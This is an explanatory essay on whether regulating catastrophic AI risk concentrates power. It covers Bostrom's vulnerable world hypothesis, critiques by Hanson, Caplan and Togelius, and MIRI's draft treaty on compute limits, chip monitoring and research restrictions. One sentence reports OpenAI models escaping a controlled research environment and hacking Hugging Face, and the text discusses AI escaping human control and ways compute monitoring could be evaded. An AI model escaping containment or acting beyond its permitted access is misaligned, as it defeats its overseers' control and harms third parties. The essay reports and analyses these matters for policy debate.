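# Does regulating AI risk lead to centralised control?

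## What the dispute is about

Governments, AI companies and their critics disagree about whether rules meant to prevent AI disasters would put too much power in too few hands. In 2026 two opposing slogans emerged, that AI is too dangerous to distribute and that it is too dangerous to centralise. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI czar, used both in August, with "powerful" in place of "dangerous". According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks attributed the first view to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the second to his own side. Amodei had already called this a "false choice" in an exchange on X with another investor, Gavin Baker. Amodei thinks that whether regulation centralises control depends on what the regulation consists of.

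People who want regulation against catastrophic risk are worried about harms that nobody could repair afterwards. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted, list four: AI systems that escape human control, misuse of AI to build biological or other weapons, war between great powers over AI, and the locking-in of harmful conditions such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. Most proposals address loss of control and misuse, including cyberattacks. Neither is purely hypothetical any more. Kahn notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. People disagree about how far such incidents point towards extinction. Barnett and Scher think extinction is the likely result of building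 superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) any time soon. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of this kind lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". MIRI also counts dictatorship as a catastrophe, so the dispute is partly about how to avoid it.

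### Weights, chips and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve the outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone may download and run and that the developer cannot recall. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

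Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI chips are processors that specialise in this arithmetic, and policy writers often count them in H100-equivalents, after a chip made by Nvidia. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single chip 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Thirty thousand chips would take 39 days at peak rate, and longer in practice because they don't sustain that rate.

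This is why so many proposals start from hardware. Weights fit on a few disks, whereas thirty thousand chips fill a data centre and draw as much electricity as a town. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy* that this gives governments a chokepoint for export controls and also makes the supply chain fragile. Hardware-based rules are weakened by algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If the threshold stays fixed while methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below it.

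### How much authority the proposals need

"Regulating AI" covers everything from paperwork to a world treaty. From least authority to most, roughly:

- Disclosure duties oblige developers to publish how they manage severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the example that Curl and Rozenshtein give of a law on catastrophic risk.
- Independent audits let outsiders examine a model without giving them a veto. OpenAI proposed an evaluator of this sort in 2026; it could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.
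- Licensing forbids developers to train or release a model without official approval. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 comes close. In the account given by The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block or withdraw those that failed, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft.
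- Chip tracking tells governments where large stocks of AI chips are and, in stronger versions, what their owners use them for. The "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher propose includes monitoring of this kind, built before anyone decides to stop anything.
- A ban on training above a limit outlaws the most dangerous runs for everybody. Barnett and Scher's "Halt" would suspend frontier development worldwide until researchers had justified confidence that it could resume safely, which might take decades.
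- A single state-run project puts frontier development itself in government hands. Barnett and Scher describe, and oppose, a "US National Project" in which Washington would race to build advanced AI and take unilateral control of its development everywhere.

The order is only rough. Chip tracking intrudes further on private property than an audit does but, unlike a licence, gives officials no say over any particular model. Supporters also combine measures from different levels. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models, despite his reputation for thinking AI too dangerous to distribute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he asked instead for narrower policies, including tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments.

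Kapoor and Narayanan would instead put the effort into resilience, which means making society better able to withstand an attack, for example by securing hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of these measures requires a government to decide which models people may have.

### The necessity claim

Critics who predict draconian authority may be making either of two distinct claims, and both depend on what "draconian" means. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a usable measure in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not themselves doing the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking through decrees or emergency powers. By this measure, a strict statute that a legislature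 has debated can be less extraordinary than a mild order that a president has signed alone.

The necessity claim is that dangerous AI cannot be controlled effectively without draconian authority. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the argument briefly. The knowledge required to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of using it. Malicious actors will ignore a licensing rule, so somebody has to find them, but surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Keeping the restrictions effective would then require "increasingly draconian measures". In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a material that is hard to make and hard to do without. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI and expect rivals, especially states, to match the frontier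 within months. Koonin, in a paper on regulating frontier development, likewise argues that the difficulty of verification sets AI apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Advocates of prohibition accept much of this argument. According to a July 2026 essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, monitoring is possible now because building superintelligence takes an enormous industrial process, but within a few years that process could shrink until monitoring is impossible. The essay therefore calls for prohibiting superintelligence now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, similarly argues that governments can keep the option of restraint at fairly small cost if they act soon. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for real monitoring and strict enforcement, but deny that this amounts to tyranny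 (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*). Another page on the site, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, describes a ban on one research programme as "a drop in the bucket" compared with everything states already regulate, and notes that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

The treaty comparison holds as long as dangerous training requires rare, conspicuous facilities, but it is much less reassuring if a modest server room is eventually enough for it.

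The dispute also depends largely on what "effective" means. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release low on their scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Delays of a few months give defenders time to repair their systems and don't require a police state. The problem arises with policies that must keep a capability away from everyone indefinitely. The necessity claim is therefore a strong objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a rather weak one to most of what legislatures have discussed so far.

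The claim would be stronger if dangerous capabilities appeared on hardware that thousands of organisations own, or if large covert training runs escaped every limited form of inspection. It would be weaker if frontier capability continued to depend on giant clusters, if inspectors learned to determine the size of a training run without reading its contents, or if defences improved fast enough that a capability did little harm by the time it spread.

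### The slide claim

The slide claim is a political forecast that modest rules, though perhaps tolerable as written, will probably grow into draconian ones whether or not anyone intends it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard gave an early warning that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and might undo social gains of the Enlightenment. Kapoor and Narayanan's later Knight Institute essay describes the mechanism. When a government tries to withhold a capability, it leaks through open-weight models, then through paid access to closed ones, and the natural response to each leak is a further restriction. They ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. They add that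 AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, so a power created to control it is likely to stay in use for the next one.

Their own historical examples support both sides. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. A 1995 bill that would have criminalised putting any bomb-making information on the internet became law only in a much narrower form. But they also say that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's growing surveillance apparatus.

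Evidence that regulating AI risk leads to centralised control would include officials using a safety power beyond the danger that justified it, temporary powers outliving their emergency, and regulatory thresholds falling without new evidence of risk. Evidence against it would include repeals, powers that lapse on schedule, courts that narrow a regulator's reach, and safety regimes that keep the same scope for decades.

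Growth in government powers over AI is not always evidence that modest rules slide into centralised control. If a rule tightens because models have become more dangerous, the tightening may be justified, even though the company it applies to will feel the same effect either way. Powers can also expand where no modest rule came first. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a government power to block releases, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Two days later the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records. That order did not grow out of a federal licensing law, because there wasn't one. Anyone testing the slide claim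 therefore has to ask what governments would have done without the earlier rule.

Someone can hold either claim without the other. Light rules might work well and still tempt officials into abuse, or they might be useless and never expand. The claims are linked when a weak rule fails publicly and the government responds with a stronger one.

### Four things called centralisation

Centralised control means decisions about AI resting with few people or bodies that others cannot effectively check, whether in a government, a company or an international body. In the public argument "centralisation" refers to at least four different shifts of power:

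- from companies to the state;
- from legislatures and courts to the executive;
- from small firms to large ones;
- from most of the world's states to one international body, or to a pair of leading powers.

A law can give the state more power over companies without giving large firms more power over small ones. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed roughly that the law should require testing of only the most capable models, with startups and academic groups exempt. This would give the state more power over companies, but if the exemption works it would also help small firms against large ones, which Amodei says is the intention. Sacks instead expects regulatory capture, in which the leading firms come to control the regulator in practice. Firms can also gain power with no regulator involved. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes the weapons and cyberattack risks seriously, but in *Concentration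 of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) he sees safety becoming the reason why "a handful of private companies" decide who may work at the frontier.

The difference between the state and its executive matters just as much. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in early 2026 for keeping limits on military use of its models, the investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now objected to it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more oversight, replied that this treats many separate questions as one. A person may want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Amodei goes further and argues that fair procedures disperse power, as courts do compared with mob justice. That holds to the extent that the procedures bind the people who run them, but the comparison with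 courts cannot show that they would do so in an agency that does not exist yet.

The trade-off is starker internationally, where a worldwide halt would take power from the leading AI companies and give some of it to whoever enforces the halt. Barnett and Scher grade each of their scenarios for the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate the US National Project "high" and their preferred halt "mid", the same grade they give to continuing with light regulation.

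## Why preventing every catastrophe might require pervasive policing

The claim that preventing every catastrophe might require pervasive policing did not begin with AI. Its most careful version, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about technology in general. The paper describes universal surveillance so vividly that readers have often mistaken the description for a recommendation. Bostrom's conclusion is more limited, and how far it applies to AI depends mostly on how many people could cause a disaster.

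### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck rather than wise policy. Balls can't be returned to the urn, because a technology can't be uninvented.

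His main example is a variation on nuclear history. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found the same method. Governments could have banned glass, but they could not have collected every piece of it. Some of the billions of people with access to the ingredients would have wanted to destroy a city.

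The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The default condition, which is the one we live in, has three features:

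- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

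He then sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about.

- Type-1: mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Type-2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating, for example because whoever launches a nuclear attack first would escape retaliation. Bostrom also puts a race to superintelligence here. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to somebody more reckless.
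- Type-2b: a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the total is devastating. A far more severe version of global warming would qualify.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers two possible remedies that look weak to him. Halting technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He guesses that halving their number would cut Type-1 risk, the risk that individuals or small groups use an easily available technology to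 cause mass destruction, by only 5% or 10%. The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than anything that exists now. Some vulnerabilities call for one of them and some for both.

Bostrom's conclusion is about general protection, meaning protection of civilisation against most black balls, including ones nobody has thought of. He accepts that narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, would protect against particular dangers, and he suggests starting with those measures.

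### The freedom tag, and what Bostrom endorses

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing by imagining that everyone wears a device around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He gives it the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the device or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

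Bostrom does not say that anyone should build this. He argues that the possibility of black balls gives a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh, and he does not say whether they do. If the vulnerable world hypothesis were twice as likely to be correct, this reason would carry about twice as much weight. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

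He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everybody else. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. The hypothesis does not favour democratic arrangements in particular. Under it, a single superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone would be sufficient.

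A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it largely unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. Technical safeguards might help, for instance by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. That is speculative, but advocates of early limits on AI now make similar arguments.

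### How risk grows with the number of actors

A little arithmetic shows why Type-1 vulnerabilities are so demanding. Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person does nothing is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million:

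| People able to cause a disaster (N) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 million | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | almost 100% |

Ten million capable people would make about ten attempts a year on average. Halving p, by persuasion or deterrence, would lower the yearly risk only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To lower it to 1%, the police would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and a 1% yearly risk still adds up to 63% over a century. But if only 10,000 people had the capability, the yearly risk would be 1% without any policing.

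These figures are only illustrative, because real actors are not independent or identical. But they show that the case for watching everybody depends on N being large, since if N is small, it is enough to watch those few actors.

### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He wrote that he had not yet seen data showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, whether through guns, germs or hacking. He cited Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By one index, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar. This evidence is a fair reason to consider the hypothesis less likely, but it can't refute it, because the record would look just as flat until somebody drew a black ball.

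Hanson also suspects that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every scenario in which weak government leads to disaster, one can invent another in which strong government does, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom looked for unfamiliar benefits of governance and largely left aside the costs because they were well known. Hanson thinks the unfamiliar costs needed the same attention.

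A government that can prevent a disaster may still fail to do so. Governments could abolish farm subsidies that do more harm than good, but they mostly keep them because farmers are better organised than taxpayers. A world state with the powers Bostrom describes would have reasons to misuse them. It could treat dissent as a threat to its mission and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom acknowledges that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking free of its control.

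The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case a decade earlier in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gives death tolls of about 20 million civilians for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. The total of 110 million is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which would be about 1.2 billion people today. Caplan asks whether such a regime could last, since the twentieth-century ones did not.

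Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then less committed leaders took over. These successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state that shut out the rest of the world would fall behind its rivals, but a totalitarian world state would have no rivals, and nobody in it could compare it with anything better. Caplan therefore worries more about political unification than about surveillance, which he thinks would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime. In one of his "particularly scary" scenarios, exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

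Caplan estimates, with what he admits is a good deal of guesswork, a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if only one country remains. Suppose that these two conditional figures are right, that unification itself causes the difference, and that lasting totalitarianism is about as bad as the catastrophe that unification prevents. Then world government is worth having only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least about 25 percentage points. It might do so in the case of Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb. Caplan grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks that history mostly vindicates moderation and inaction.

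In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger was what it might become later. By his argument, a treaty with inspectors is less worrying because it leaves the number of countries unchanged. It becomes a problem if the inspectorate gradually grows into a political union, as he imagines a global environmental agency doing. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that the idea of campaigns against climate change or asteroids leading to a totalitarian state had never kept him awake.

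The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited that volume with Bostrom, suspects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression creates some of the people it is supposed to stop. Surveillance may therefore reduce the share of attempts that succeed but increase p. With ten million capable people, police who stop 99.9% of attempts hold the yearly risk at 1%, but if living under such policing makes people ten times as likely to try, the risk rises to almost 10%. The effect is plausible, but his main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence of how large the effect is. He would rather map which technologies are dangerous before anyone develops them.

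### Whether AI fits

The computer scientist Julian Togelius thinks that AI regulation would lead to pervasive policing. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), he points out that today's most impressive systems rest on fairly simple mathematics that any computer can perform. If a law restricts one method, researchers will reach the same capability by another. If it restricts large models, they may combine many small ones or spread the work over many machines. An effective law would therefore have to let some authority monitor what people compute on their own laptops and phones, under a definition of AI that keeps changing. Togelius calls this "draconian and an absolute nightmare", and he sees no credible existential threat that would justify it. He would regulate products, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis, rather than the underlying technology.

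Any computer can do the arithmetic needed to train an AI system, but a large training run needs a great deal of it. A laptop that performs 10^13 operations a second would take more than 300,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A million such laptops could in theory finish in about four months, if home internet connections could carry the traffic between them and someone could recruit that many laptops without being noticed. Togelius's argument is stronger for future methods, because nobody knows what the next breakthrough will require. No breakthrough has yet let hobbyists train dangerous systems at home, but if one did, regulators would be in the position of a government trying to confiscate all the glass.

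Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) made a more limited case in an online debate about pausing AI, whose contributions are listed in *AI Pause Debate 2023*. He argued against an indefinite pause. He put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%, counting any legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He thought a temporary pause might well become indefinite because nobody knew how to prove a new system safe.

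A country that broke such a pause could become immensely rich, and governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. As training became cheaper, small groups could break the pause too. Enforcers would also have to suppress better training methods, which come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so they would be policing what most people regard as free speech. Barnett concluded that maintaining the pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He called this conclusion uncertain and did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting such a state. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was imminent.

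Some of his own examples count against his argument. The ban on above-ground nuclear tests dates from 1963, and many countries have long-standing bans on human cloning, all without a world government. But a country that clones people gains very little, whereas Barnett expects a country that builds advanced AI to gain a great deal. This difference probably matters most, and it depends partly on what governments believe. If they came to share Barnett and Scher's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would have much less reason to break a ban. The argument is also much weaker against shorter pauses. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), describes one that would last only until a regulatory agency was in place, with measures such as chip export restrictions reserved for countries that refused to cooperate.

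The main reply to both Togelius and Matthew Barnett is that N is small for now, because frontier training still depends on scarce, conspicuous hardware. Togelius says nuclear arms control has worked because a weapons programme takes billions of dollars and thousands of people, which makes it fairly easy to track. Much the same is true of a frontier training run. Bostrom accepts that when a dangerous technology is new and needs special equipment, screening the few people with access can reduce the risk and buy time for other measures.

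The risk can be large even when N is small. If ten developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 10% a year. But the remedy would be rules for those ten organisations, and nobody else would have to wear a surveillance tag. If the danger came from a race between them, it would be a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance helps much with those and thinks it could even make them worse. Type-2a vulnerabilities require a reliable agreement among a few powerful states. Such an agreement also concentrates authority, but over governments and large companies rather than everybody's private life.

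Even so, controlling chips requires more care than controlling uranium. Officials can track uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips are general-purpose, so strict control of how people use them could intrude on much of ordinary business and private life. Whoever ran the controls would have power over a resource that much of the economy depends on. In a country where democracy was already weakening, a government could use that power to entrench itself, perhaps permanently. Strict controls could therefore cause an irreversible catastrophe of their own, though the risk is lower when the controls are milder.

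Far more people can use a frontier model than the few organisations that can train one. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor its customers and refuse the dangerous ones, which is a private form of policing. It loses that control once it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. For misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, N is then the number of users, which could be in the millions. Limits on training are therefore much better suited to preventing a superintelligence that hasn't been built yet than to containing abilities that have already spread.

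## Limits on computing power, and why they tighten over time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI staff, is one of the most detailed plans for limiting AI training. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, that describes how a coalition led by the United States and China could carry out the worldwide halt MIRI favours. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist. Their draft is a good test of the worry that compute limits tighten over time, because it gives specific numbers and they discuss the problem openly.

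### What the draft would prohibit

The rules for a new model depend on the size of its training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical staff and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
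- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

Many models above the limit already exist, and anyone can download some of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people running these, so they propose limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which would prevent large modifications. The coalition could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

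The ban starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. To leave some margin, the proposal sets the limit below the level at which danger was expected with 2025 methods. A direct limit on capabilities would be the proposal's first choice, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The proposal limits compute instead because inspectors can measure it.

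People could evade a ban on large training runs by carrying them out in secret, so the draft also limits hardware. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Under fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore train small models quite easily, but would find a banned run impractical.

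Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Owners would have to declare their chips, and governments would check the declarations against several years of sales records, interview people who build data centres, and send in the police if they suspected concealment. Owners of big data centres could keep their chips in place under monitoring, but those with smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

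Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of sixteen chips is well below that. They chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, but they acknowledge that the coalition might have to reduce it to eight.

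### The arithmetic of a falling limit

Suppose that training methods improve by a factor g every year. A capability that needs C FLOP at the start then needs only C/g^t after t years. In the conference version of the draft, Scher and colleagues take g to be 3, based on past trends. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6. If governments want the ban to keep stopping the same capabilities, they have to lower it like this:

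| Years | Ban at 3-fold progress (FLOP) | Chips equal to the original 16 | Ban at 6-fold progress (FLOP) | Chips equal to the original 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 0.01 |

One chip can do what sixteen did after about 2.5 years at the threefold rate, or 1.5 years at the sixfold rate. A laptop that performs 10^13 operations a second would match the original sixteen chips after 6.7 years at the threefold rate, or 4.1 years at the sixfold rate. After four years at the threefold rate, the ban's threshold has fallen almost to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody needed permission at the start.

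If governments instead leave the ban at 10^24 FLOP and training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after four years the largest legal training run would produce a model that would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the figure would be 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

These figures assume that progress is steady, that improvements found on huge training runs work equally well on small ones, and that people outside the monitored sites learn about them straight away. They also assume that chips don't get faster. If chips did, the times would be shorter still. The true rate of progress is very uncertain. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, one of the draft's authors, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, work that needs sixteen chips would need only one after about eight months. Progress can also come in jumps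 that an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

On the other hand, a treaty would probably slow progress even if it didn't ban research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. If a treaty cut this compute to 1% of its former level and researchers carried on as before, progress would run at 0.01^0.45, or roughly an eighth, of its old speed. It would then take about 20 years for one chip to do the work of sixteen if efficiency had previously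 grown threefold a year, and about 12 years if it had grown sixfold. Nobody has tested the formula under anything like a ban, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that extending the historical trend overstates how fast a strict limit would have to fall.

The safety margin gives governments some time too. If 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the truly dangerous level, they can leave the ban unchanged for about two years at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. Lowering the hardware limit from sixteen chips to eight gains much less time, under eight months at the threefold rate and under five at the sixfold rate. Because the hardware limit starts so close to the lowest one governments can enforce, they could not keep up with fast progress for long by lowering it.

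### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues write that if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, but say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They therefore propose to stop the improvement by restricting research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say that they are not excited about this one.

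The draft would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for spreading a training run over many separate sites, or for evading the compute limits in other ways;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A lecturer who explained a new training method to students could be breaking the law. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. The boundary between applied and general research would be hard to draw, and the office could move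 it. A more efficient way to train a medical model, for example, may well be a more efficient way to train a general one.

The precedents for this aren't very comforting. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment it existed, even if a private person had worked it out. Courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which had planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but they did so voluntarily. AI efficiency research is also far more widespread than bomb design ever was. It is routine work at companies and universities, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the know-how is already distributed.

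To check on researchers, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The two countries would also track these people's employment and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Domestic agencies would impose penalties, which the authors say may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. They also propose using money as well as threats, and mention a 1990s programme that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

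How many people this would affect depends on who could make a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring 5,000 specialists would be a heavy burden on them but would leave nearly everyone else alone, which is better for civil liberties than inspecting every laptop. But Scher and colleagues also say that a few researchers with common hardware might be enough to develop an alternative kind of AI. If so, governments would be under pressure to keep monitoring more people, much as they would have been under pressure to keep tightening limits on chips.

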